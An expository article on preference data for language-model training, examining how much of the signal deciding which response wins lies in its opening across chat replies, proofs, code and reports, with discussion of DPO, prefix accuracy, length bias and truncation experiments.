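# Where the preference signal sits in chat answers, proofs, code and long reports

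## Preference data and where different kinds of writing put the main point

Preference data are records of comparisons between texts. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator, a person paid to judge responses, marks the better one. The two responses and the label form a preference pair. AI companies collect these pairs in bulk to train models to write more of what annotators favoured, and to compare finished models by counting how often one model's responses beat another's.

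Annotators usually work from written guidelines as well as taste, so a written rule about where to put the answer can reach a model through their labels. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) was the first draft of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI intended it partly to guide researchers and data labelers producing data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training models on human judgments. The company had not yet used the draft in that form, though parts of it came from documents it had used for RLHF.

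A preference label records which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not which part of the text decided it. An annotator who prefers a 900-word response for a correct figure in its last paragraph gives the same label as one who liked its first sentence. The preference signal, meaning the information in the two responses that lets a judge predict which one wins, could therefore be anywhere in the text.

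### From a label to a training loss

Most training on preference pairs rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "beats". $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a one-half probability of winning. A response that scores 1 higher than the other wins with probability about 0.73, and one that scores 2 higher wins with probability about 0.88.

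A reward model is a neural network that takes in a whole response and outputs one number, $r$. Training adjusts the model until the responses that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they were compared with.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the expected score while keeping the model close to a reference model. The best possible model for that goal has a known form, and solving it for the score gives

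$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this best model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

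$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. In each pair, the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters.

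The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $T$ the number of tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. For any one pair, each training step multiplies every term in these sums by the same factor. A courteous phrase in the preferred response gets the same upward weight as the figure that won the comparison. There is one exception. If both responses begin with identical tokens, those terms are equal and drop out of the difference, so the update falls entirely on what follows the first point of divergence.

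Whole-response labels work because there are many of them. If polite phrases appear equally often in winning and losing responses, their effects roughly cancel out across the dataset, while the effects of features that annotators consistently reward add up. But averaging can only recover features that influenced the labels, so if annotators never read the last third of the responses, more pairs will not teach a model what belongs there.

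### Genre and order

How much of the main point an opening reveals depends on the kind of writing. In "Genre as Social Action" (1984), Carolyn Miller defined genres as typified rhetorical actions based in recurrent situations, classifying texts by what people do with them and treating shared form as a consequence. John Swales took a related view of research writing in *Genre Analysis* (1990). In his account, introductions to research articles typically make three moves: they establish a territory, find a niche in it, and then occupy the niche. The article's own contribution comes in the third move, so someone who reads only the first paragraph may learn a good deal about the field without learning what the article contributes.

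News reporters put the most important facts in the first sentence or two and the rest in falling order of importance, a structure called the inverted pyramid. Readers can stop at any point and still have the gist, and an editor short of space can cut from the bottom. Answer-first chat replies are similar, with the answer at the start and the support after it.

| Genre | What usually comes first | Where a decisive flaw can lie |
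|---|---|---|
| News story | The main facts | Mostly in the first sentences |
| Answer-first chat reply | The answer | In the answer or in its support |
| Proof | The statement to prove | At any step, including the last |
| Program | Imports and definitions | In any line, or in a line that is absent |
| Report with a summary | The findings in brief | In the summary, or in evidence pages later |
| Report without a summary | The question and its background | Anywhere, with the conclusions at the end |

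The theorem at the top of a proof usually comes from the prompt. Both responses therefore contain it, so it cannot distinguish them, even though it can make a proof look answer-first.

Programs have no main point in this sense. Their order depends on the language's rules, which generally require a name to exist before code that uses it runs. A missing check for empty input also has no position, so a reader can be sure it is missing only after looking everywhere it could have been.

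Reports with a summary are the most similar to chat answers, but the similarity can mislead because a summary may read much the same whether the evidence behind it is sound or weak.

### Answer-first as a written rule

Chatbots habitually put the answer first, and they have also been explicitly instructed to do so. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to answer a question directly rather than with a list of facts, and to follow the answer with the rationale where appropriate. For example, a model asked for the capital of France should name Paris at once rather than begin with the country's location, history and cuisine.

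OpenAI also ranked the possible orders of answer and explanation. A high-quality answer, with or without an explanation after it, ranked slightly above reasoning that leads up to a high-quality answer, and both ranked far above a low-quality answer. Order therefore mattered much less than being right. In one example, the question is how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The best reply gives about 100 and then lists its assumptions. A reply that works through the estimate and reaches the same figure at the end has only "minor issues". A reply that gives the figure with no explanation is a violation, and so is one that opens with an answer of a million.

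The rule had an exception for hard problems when a model could not reason in hidden text before replying. Avoiding errors then took priority over directness, and the ideal reply might look more like an inner monologue than a textbook solution. OpenAI's own example replies did not all put the answer first either. For a pair of simultaneous equations, the steps come first, then the solution, then a check by substitution. For a request to add type annotations to a function that finds the smallest number in a list, the revised code comes first, so a user who copies it and stops reading would miss the more useful part of the reply, a warning that the function may return zero for a list of positive numbers.

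OpenAI has since rewritten much of this document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an August 2026 revision that removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. The exception for hard problems looks like guidance of that kind. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, rebuilt the document on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own agency, and acting with care. OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style is now to adapt to what people prefer.

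The change is easy to overstate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, though he regretted cuts to sections such as "Love humanity" and "Be curious". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. On the day of the rewrite, according to Releasebot, the company also updated GPT-6 to give free users of its chat product more concise replies. Still, for anyone writing annotator guidelines today, the 2025 ranking is best read as a record of what one developer wanted then. If style follows people's preferences, evidence about those preferences has to supply more of the guidance that a written rule used to give, so it becomes more important to know what annotators were responding to.

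Usability research also supports putting the answer first, for a narrow range of tasks. *Site AI Chatbots*, a summary of a Nielsen Norman Group study, describes nine participants who each tried two or three of eight chatbots on company and organisation websites. They skipped greetings and typed short requests such as "What are the fees?", and their follow-up messages became shorter and closer to keywords. The advice drawn from the study is a "truncated pyramid", with the essentials first. The study is reasonable evidence about quick lookups on a website, but it provides little evidence about how someone would compare two proofs or two forty-page reports.

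### Three questions about location

The claim that one response is better "from the start" can be about where the two responses differ in quality, where a reader could first notice the difference, or where the reader stops reading. Where a reader could notice the difference depends on what they know and are willing to check. Preference data collection can go wrong by mixing up these three meanings.

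The piano tuner example works as a test case if we make the bad reply a little less absurd. Suppose two replies each open with an estimate and then explain it, and both say the city needs 50,000 tunings a year. One opens with about 100 tuners and explains that each manages 500 tunings a year. The other opens with about 1,000 and explains that each manages 50.

- **Where they differ:** in the first sentence, at the number.
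- **Where a reader could notice:** for a piano tuner, at the number. Most people have no idea how many tuners a city supports, and their first real chance comes at the end, where 50 tunings a year turns out to mean about one a week.
- **Where the reader stops:** an annotator who stops after the first sentence has seen the difference without being able to recognise it. The label will then rest on a guess, or on something irrelevant such as tone.

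When a response gives its answer first, the result of a mistake appears at the top of the page and the evidence of the mistake appears further down. A difference between two responses' openings therefore helps only readers who can already judge the answer.

Chat replies can also differ in ways that first appear well after the opening. OpenAI gave two sample replies to a request for a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line. Both open with the same sentence, but only the good one ends by advising the user to double-check the syllable counts. In another example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the better reply doesn't mention the unorthodox syllable pattern until its second paragraph. OpenAI wrote these examples to illustrate rules, so they show that late differences occur in chat but not how common they are.

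### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that the opening usually determines which response is preferred in answer-first chat, but usually does not in proofs, programs and long reports. The natural measure is prefix accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge who sees only the openings picks the response preferred on full reading. Guessing gives 50 per cent when there are two responses and no ties. If the hypothesis is right, then as the openings get longer, prefix accuracy should rise quickly and then flatten in chat, and stay low until late in the text in the other genres.

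The hypothesis would be less plausible if prefix accuracy for chat stayed near 50 per cent until the closing lines, or if the openings of proofs, programs or reports predicted the preference as well as chat openings do. The second result would need careful interpretation, because a stronger model may write tidier openings and also make fewer mistakes on the last page. The opening could then predict the preference even though the flaw comes later. Using pairs from the same model reduces this problem, and using pairs with identical openings and a planted late error removes it.

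Length alone could produce the predicted pattern. A 100-token opening may be half of a chat reply but is less than two per cent of a 6,000-token report. If the gap between genres disappears once the openings match in both token count and share of the whole text, then length explains it, and a long chat answer should show the same pattern as a report.

The hypothesis could also pass a test merely because annotators stopped reading early. Their labels would then agree with the opening because they saw little else, and the winner would seem to be clear from the start in any genre. A fair test therefore needs labels from people who are known to have read to the end, or a standard that does not depend on a reader's patience, such as whether the program passes its tests.

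## How to measure how much of a preference shows in the opening

Prefix accuracy is simple to measure once people have read both responses in each pair to the end and labelled the better one. An evaluator cuts both responses at several points, for example after 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of their length, and shows the two openings to a fresh judge, who picks the one that probably belongs to the better response. The evaluator then plots the share of picks that match the label against the cut point.

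The judge can be a person, a prompted language model, or a reward model that scores each opening. Each person should see a given pair at only one cut, because someone who has read half of each response can't forget it when judging a quarter. Some of the fresh judges should read the full responses, because even careful readers disagree. If a second reader of the full text matches the label only 75 per cent of the time, judges who see only the openings will rarely do better.

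The wording of the question also matters. Prefix accuracy is about prediction, so "Which response will turn out better?" is a more suitable question than "Which opening is better?", which can be answered by judging only the opening's prose.

### The share of accuracy retained

A prefix accuracy of 65 per cent is impressive if full readers reach 70 and much less so if they reach 95. To put datasets on one scale, compare how far each accuracy rises above guessing:

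$$R(c) = \frac{A(c) - 0.5}{A(\text{full}) - 0.5}$$

Here $A(c)$ is the prefix accuracy at cut $c$, and $A(\text{full})$ is the accuracy of the same kind of judge on whole responses. If judges match 65 per cent of labels when they read only the openings and 75 per cent when they read the full text, the openings retain 0.15/0.25, or 60 per cent, of the above-chance accuracy.

This ratio is noisy. With 400 pairs in each condition, and treating the two samples as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around that 60 per cent runs from roughly 39 to 81. With 1,600 pairs in each condition, the interval narrows to about 11 points either side. When full accuracy is itself close to 50 per cent, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio means very little.

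Ties can also distort the result. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare the openings of replies in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between AI assistant replies. With openings of five tokens, the models favoured the eventual winner in fewer than 45 per cent of pairs, which looks worse than chance. This is probably because the GPT-4 prompt asked for a separate verdict when two answers were the same, and the agreement formula counts that verdict as a miss. If a fifth of the pairs tie and the judge guesses on the rest, the score is 40 per cent, but counting each tie as half a success raises it to 50.

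### Why an ordinary reward model is a poor judge of openings

Reward models are an appealing way to judge openings because they can score thousands of them with little compute. Most can output a score after every token, but standard training applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the score after the last token, so it doesn't give the earlier scores a meaning.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models so that the score at each token estimates the final score. The method is called temporally coherent reward modeling, and it adds two terms to the usual loss. Write $r_k$ for the score after the first $k$ tokens of a response and $r_T$ for the score after all $T$ of them. The first term, lookahead consistency, penalises the distance between each intermediate score and the final one:

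$$L_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_T]\big)^2$$

The second, smoothness, penalises jumps between neighbouring tokens:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=2}^{T} \big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

The operator $\text{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", treats the quantity inside it as a fixed number, so training pulls the earlier score towards the later one and never the reverse. The full loss for a pair adds both terms, for both responses, to the Bradley–Terry loss:

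$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + a_{\text{smooth}}\big(L_{\text{smooth}}^{w} + L_{\text{smooth}}^{l}\big) + a_{\text{look}}\big(L_{\text{look}}^{w} + L_{\text{look}}^{l}\big)$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. The main experiments used weights of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead. Nikulkov says the stop-gradient protects accuracy on full responses, but in the paper's comparison for the lookahead term, accuracy was mostly higher without it. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3 per cent with the stop-gradient and 90.8 per cent without it.

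Squared error is what gives the intermediate scores their meaning. The single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of outcomes is their mean. If many training responses begin in similar ways and end differently, the best available score for that beginning is the average of their final scores:

$$r_k \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_T \mid x,\, y_{\le k}\,\big]$$

The smoothness term trains each score toward the same target indirectly. It moves the score one token before the end toward the average final score, the score before that toward the average of those averages, and so on back to the start.

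Nikulkov trained on 90 per cent of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a public dataset of preference pairs, and tested on the rest. The midpoint test compares the scores halfway through each response. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, as the starting point, the new method was right on 88.9 per cent of pairs at the midpoint and 93.6 per cent at the end. An ordinary reward model built from the same starting point on the same data scored 60.1 and 93.5 per cent. The retained shares are

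$$\frac{0.889 - 0.5}{0.936 - 0.5} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.601 - 0.5}{0.935 - 0.5} \approx 0.23$$

Someone who had run only the ordinary model would have concluded that most of the preference signal in this dataset arrives in the second half. The other base models tell a similar story (retained shares calculated from Nikulkov's accuracies):

| Base model | Ordinary: midpoint, end | Retained | Temporally coherent: midpoint, end | Retained |
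|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0%, 83.9% | −6% | 63.5%, 84.2% | 39% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3%, 86.5% | 6% | 57.6%, 86.5% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4%, 90.3% | 1% | 78.1%, 89.7% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0%, 90.3% | 5% | 74.3%, 90.4% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1%, 93.2% | 23% | 88.7%, 93.6% | 89% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1%, 93.5% | 23% | 88.9%, 93.6% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1%, 92.6% | 3% | 84.7%, 92.5% | 82% |

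Every row uses the same pairs, yet the retained share ranges from 21 to 89 per cent even among the temporally coherent models. The weights on the added terms also matter. With Llama 3.1 8B and the smoothness term alone, raising that term's weight from 0 to 3 increased midpoint accuracy from 53.4 to 82.1 per cent, while final accuracy fell only from 92.6 to 91.5 per cent. A low retained share is therefore weak evidence that the signal comes late, unless other tests show that the judge can evaluate partial text.

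Even the 89 per cent may understate how much of the preference shows in the first halves. Nikulkov checked whether the intermediate scores were true averages of the final ones and found that the leftover errors correlated with the scores, which suggests that the model was not using all the information in the text.

A high retained share can mislead too. Nikulkov also trained a reward model with a DPO-style objective, and on Qwen3-32B it scored 78.3 per cent at the midpoint and 82.6 per cent at the end. It therefore retained 87 per cent, almost as much as the temporally coherent model, but only because the DPO-style model was much worse at judging whole responses. Any report of the ratio should include both accuracies.

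The 89 per cent figure comes from one dataset and pools all the kinds of writing in it. Training capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so the figure is weak evidence about long reports. Before using it, a planner would want to know who or what assigned the Skywork labels and how often the longer response won. Nikulkov ran the same method on two other datasets, training and testing on each separately. The retained share at the midpoint was about 72 per cent on HH-RLHF, where people chose the winners, and about 82 per cent on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences. A separate run on Skywork also gave about 82 per cent. The lower share on HH-RLHF might reflect human judgment, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

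Intermediate scores can also show when evidence against a response appears. For rejected responses, the error in predicting the final score fell quickly at first and then slowly. Nikulkov interprets this to mean that wrong information can be detected early, whereas missing information becomes clear only as the response nears its end. The score also often jumped at the token that marks the end of the response, because until then the text could still have added something right or wrong. If this interpretation is correct, the test will detect a missing caveat or line of code only late in the response, regardless of where it belonged.

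### Correlations between partial and full scores

Engineers were already using partial scores to save computation. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) wanted to speed up a common procedure in which a language model writes many responses and a reward model keeps the best. In one example, they generated 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every response whose partial score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5 per cent of the tokens and kept the winner.

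This case is favourable because the prompt asked how to break into someone's bank account, and a model tends to refuse or comply in its first few words. Nobody knows the eventual winner's partial score in advance. Sun and colleagues also calculated correlations separately for each of 100 prompts and found that partial and full scores rose together.

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each prompt in UltraFeedback. They used a reward model called ArmoRM to score the first 100 tokens of each response and then the whole response, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores.

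Some of that correlation is automatic, because a response shorter than 100 tokens is identical to its own opening and gets the same score twice. Wang and colleagues point out the straight line that these responses form on their plot. The plot also appears to pool responses to different prompts. If some prompts draw high scores for every response, the correlation rises without helping to predict which of two responses to the same prompt will win.

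Taken at face value, 0.81 is also less decisive than it sounds. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the probability that they put a random pair in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.81$, $A(c)$ is about 0.80, so roughly one pair in five changes order after the first 100 tokens. If the label is the reward model's verdict on the full text, full accuracy is 100 per cent by definition, and the retained share becomes $2A(c) - 1$, or 0.60 here. Without ties, this share equals Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Kendall's $\tau$, calculated within prompts, is better to publish than a correlation between partial and full scores.

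These correlations seem at odds with the results for Nikulkov's ordinary reward models, whose accuracy was close to chance at the midpoint. The difference may come partly from how the researchers read out the score. Nikulkov took the output at a middle token, where ordinary training doesn't optimize it. Adding the usual end marker to the cut text and scoring it as a finished response gives the model the kind of input it was trained to score. Both methods are easy to try.

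### Length shows through the cut

Suppose one response has 480 tokens and the other 120. Keeping the first 25 per cent of each leaves openings of 120 and 30 tokens, so a judge who always picks the longer opening also always picks the longer response. Reward models may favour longer openings without anyone intending it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that longer openings scored higher on average.

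People also tend to rate longer responses higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the rating. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 points for lists and headings.

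Asking annotators what they value is unlikely to reveal this. In PRISM's survey, people rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but their relative priorities did not predict how heavily they weighted length. Spontaneous complaints were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less.

The preference for longer responses is not all bias. The median PRISM response had only 57 words, so an extra sentence may well add something useful. Participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that winning responses were systematically longer and linked this to longer answers seeming better even when they were no safer.

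The simplest control is to always pick the longer response. If that rule matches 64 per cent of the labels and a proportional opening matches 66, the opening may have added very little. A stronger check is to repeat the whole test on pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10 per cent. Pairs from a single model may also help. When PRISM participants later chose between two samples from the same model, the length association was 1.84 points. Nikulkov's midpoint is a proportional cut, so some of the 88.9 per cent could come from length, and the paper's accuracy figures alone don't show how much.

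Cutting both responses at the same number of tokens hides their full lengths, but the openings can still hint at them. *Infinite Sampling* (2025) describes a small model that predicts the length of a response from its first few tokens. Its accuracy improved until it had seen about 16 tokens, with little gain after that. A person can also guess that a response will be long from an opening such as "There are seven factors to consider".

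A fixed cut also leaves short responses whole. If the cut is at 100 tokens, a 90-token response stays complete while a longer one stops mid-sentence, and some automated judges may score the longer one lower for that. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, compared five language-model judges on 35 truncated and 365 complete responses. All five scored the truncated responses lower for following instructions, and four scored them much lower for relevance. The truncated responses may have been worse anyway, since a rambling answer is more likely to hit a length limit. Still, it is safer to drop pairs in which either response ends before the cut, and to tell the judge that both texts are incomplete, as Xie and colleagues did.

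### Where to place the cut

Cutting a response in the middle of a clause can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Li and colleagues compared fixed-length cuts with cuts at the boundaries of small units of meaning. A language model's uncertainty about the next token is usually low inside a phrase and higher when a new one begins, so they used spikes in uncertainty to find the boundaries. They recommended a threshold that splits each response into 5 to 10 pieces. On HH-RLHF, a standard reward model judged responses cut at these boundaries almost as accurately as full responses, and more accurately than responses cut at fixed lengths.

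Ending the prefix at a full stop may work nearly as well. When Li and colleagues used full stops as boundaries while generating text, the results got similar quality ratings but took more computation. Although they tested generation rather than prefix accuracy, their result makes the end of a sentence a reasonable default.

| Cut | What it holds equal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of length | Relative position in each response | The longer response gets the longer opening |
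| Token count | The amount of text the judge sees | Short responses may be complete while long ones have barely begun |
| Structural unit, such as a sentence, proof step, function or section | Whether the judge sees finished thoughts | Units vary in size, so one opening may contain much more than the other |

Comparing genres requires two plots of accuracy, one by token count and one by share of the response, and a difference between genres means little unless it appears in both. Cutting responses at structural boundaries is the best way to find where accuracy rises within a genre. In a report, for example, accuracy might jump at the end of the summary or only after the methods section.

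### Predicting the winner without seeing what decided it

Even if prefix accuracy is high, length explains little of it, and the judge is good, the deciding content could still come later. Nikulkov makes this point about the method's own scores, which estimate how a response will turn out on average once finished, not the quality of the opening alone.

Wang and colleagues had a strong model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write the first few tokens of a response and a weaker model write the rest. The finished responses scored significantly higher than ones the weaker model wrote alone, even when the strong model wrote fewer than ten tokens. Ten tokens can hold a short answer, but more often they hold about the first half of a sentence, so the plausible explanation is that a good opening improves what the weaker model writes next. Part of the gain may also come from sampling the endings at a lower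 temperature, which made the weaker model's choices more predictable.

Sampling new endings can help separate these cases. The original model writes several new endings for each opening, and judges compare the new pairs in full. If the same opening keeps winning, it either contains the deciding content or reliably leads to it. If the winner changes with the ending, the original preference probably came from something after the opening.

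In some pairs, the opening doesn't show which response is better. One of Nikulkov's examples is a short, answer-first chat reply to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The faulty response gives the seventh number as 10 instead of 8. The two responses are identical up to that point, so no judge can do better than chance before it. The temporally coherent model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as later numbers come out right.

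### Agreement with people

Most of the numbers above measure agreement with a reward model or with labels that came partly from models. This matters because automated judges can agree on a verdict about an opening that the final label does not support. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human judges, on more than 65 per cent of openings at every length tested. Yet the reward models matched the full-response label on only 57 per cent of pairs at 5 tokens and 60 per cent at 50. After further training on truncated pairs, the best reached about 65 per cent at 50 tokens. The paper calls the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 verdicts "human preferences", which is easy to misread in a summary of its results.

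The closest evidence from human readers comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read pairs of responses. They often chose before they finished reading, and the words they skipped tended to be near the ends of the responses. This shows where the annotators' attention went, but not whether a second person who saw only the openings would have picked the same winner.

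A brief search of preprints found no study that plots prefix accuracy by genre with human readers, but it did not cover journals or the wider web, so one may exist. The experiment would not be especially large, since four genres with 400 pairs each, judged once at each of four cuts and once in full, would take 8,000 judgments plus the original labels.

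## What happens when preference data is cut to its opening

Researchers measure prefix accuracy by cutting the text that a judge sees. They can also cut, or truncate, the text that a model learns from and check how much worse the trained model is. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that models trained on the first 40 or 50 per cent of each response often did about as well as models trained on whole responses. They concluded that the preference signal is mostly in the early tokens. The paper was released in May 2025 and published at a workshop on text generation and evaluation that July.

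### Reward models trained on openings

Qi and colleagues used three public collections of preference pairs: Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a version of UltraFeedback, and a set from the RLHFlow project. They cut both responses in every pair to the first 50, 40, 33 or 25 per cent of their tokens and kept the original label. They trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on each version, starting from gemma-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google.

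They tested these reward models on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model's score is the share of pairs it gets right. The core set has 358 pairs in the Chat category, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning, which covers maths and code.

| Training data | RewardBench score (%) | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
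|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Chat | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| | Reasoning | 70.4 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| | Total | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | Chat | 79.5 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| | Reasoning | 70.6 | 69.0 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 56.5 |
| | Total | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | Chat | 95.5 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 82.9 |
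| | Reasoning | 59.8 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 62.5 | 57.2 |
| | Total | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

Small differences between the totals mean little. Lambert and colleagues give the four core categories equal weight, but the totals in *Shallow Preference Signals* are not plain means of the category scores. With plain means, Skywork's small gain at 40 per cent becomes a small loss, from 75.9 on full data to 75.2, and UltraFeedback's two-point loss becomes a gain of about one point. Qi and colleagues also report only one score for each setting, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change if the same model were trained again. It's safer to say that a small reward model lost little overall when trained on the first half of each response, and several points when trained on the first quarter.

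Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models for the four qualities that UltraFeedback rates. Average accuracy was 88 per cent on full data, 88.3 at half length, 85.5 at 30 per cent, 79.5 at 20 per cent and 70.5 at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the model for instruction following lost the most accuracy, falling from 91 to 74, while the model for truthfulness fell only from 85 to 81. This is plausible, since a response can break an instruction anywhere, including by leaving something out. But they describe the experiment once as training on cut responses and once as evaluating on them, so it is unclear whether these numbers are prefix accuracies.

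### Why the category scores do not locate the signal

If the preference signal comes early in chat responses and late in reasoning responses, truncating the training responses should lower Reasoning scores more than Chat scores. The UltraFeedback results roughly fit this prediction. When responses are cut to 25 per cent of their length, Reasoning falls by 14 points and Chat by 3. The Skywork results show the opposite pattern. At 40 per cent, Chat falls from 0.807 to 0.704 while Reasoning rises from 0.704 to 0.810. With RLHFlow data, Reasoning rises by 24 points at half length but drops below its full-length score at 25 per cent.

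Qi and colleagues truncated only the training responses in the Skywork test and left the RewardBench responses whole, so the result isn't evidence that reasoning is decided early. A Chat score measures how well a reward model judges complete chat replies after training on a mixture of shortened texts, not how much of the difference between two chat replies is in their openings. Truncating the code in the training data could also change how the model scores chat replies, and truncating the chat could change how it scores code.

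The Reasoning scores are even harder to interpret because of how Lambert and colleagues built the pairs. Each of the 984 code pairs contains a correct program and a buggy one, which often differ by only one or two tokens. In each of the 447 maths pairs, the better response is a human-written reference solution and the worse one is a wrong answer from a version of GPT-4. A reward model can therefore separate the maths pairs by style without checking the steps. Lambert and colleagues warn that formats in the reasoning data may contain such spurious cues. The maths pairs also count for half of the Reasoning score, although they make up less than a third of the pairs.

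Some of the benchmark scores suggest that this is a real problem. A reward model that couldn't judge mathematics and ignored style would get about half of the maths pairs right. Beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, which Lambert and colleagues tested, got 8.7 per cent right, though it averaged about 60 per cent on code. Another model got 4.3 per cent of the maths pairs right. Scores this far below chance are more likely to come from a consistent preference for GPT-4's writing style over that of the human solutions than from an inability to judge mathematics.

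The same thing could produce a rise in Reasoning after truncation. A reward model trained on whole responses may learn to give long, itemised answers high scores and terse human solutions low ones. Training on openings might weaken that bias, which would raise the model's maths score without making it any better at mathematics. If accuracy on code stayed the same, a rise of 21 points on the maths pairs would account for the whole improvement with Skywork data. Qi and colleagues don't report maths and code separately, so this remains a guess.

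A better experiment would cut the training and test responses independently and report each genre separately. It would also need pairs in which the right and wrong answers share a style.

There are two other reasons why a model might do well without the endings. First, the signal might be spread throughout a response rather than concentrated at the start. Tone, fluency and formatting run through a whole response, and a model could learn them from any large piece of it. Qi and colleagues always kept the beginning, so they didn't check whether the last 40 per cent, or a random 40 per cent, would have worked as well. Second, the reward model may be too small to follow a proof to its last step, in which case removing that step wouldn't affect its performance.

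### DPO on shortened responses

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Skywork pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compared its responses to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of longer responses, was 21.45 per cent before DPO and 24.90 after training on whole responses. When the training responses were cut to half their length, it was 25.19; at 40 per cent of their length, 24.85; at 33 per cent, 23.51; and at 25 per cent, 21.13.

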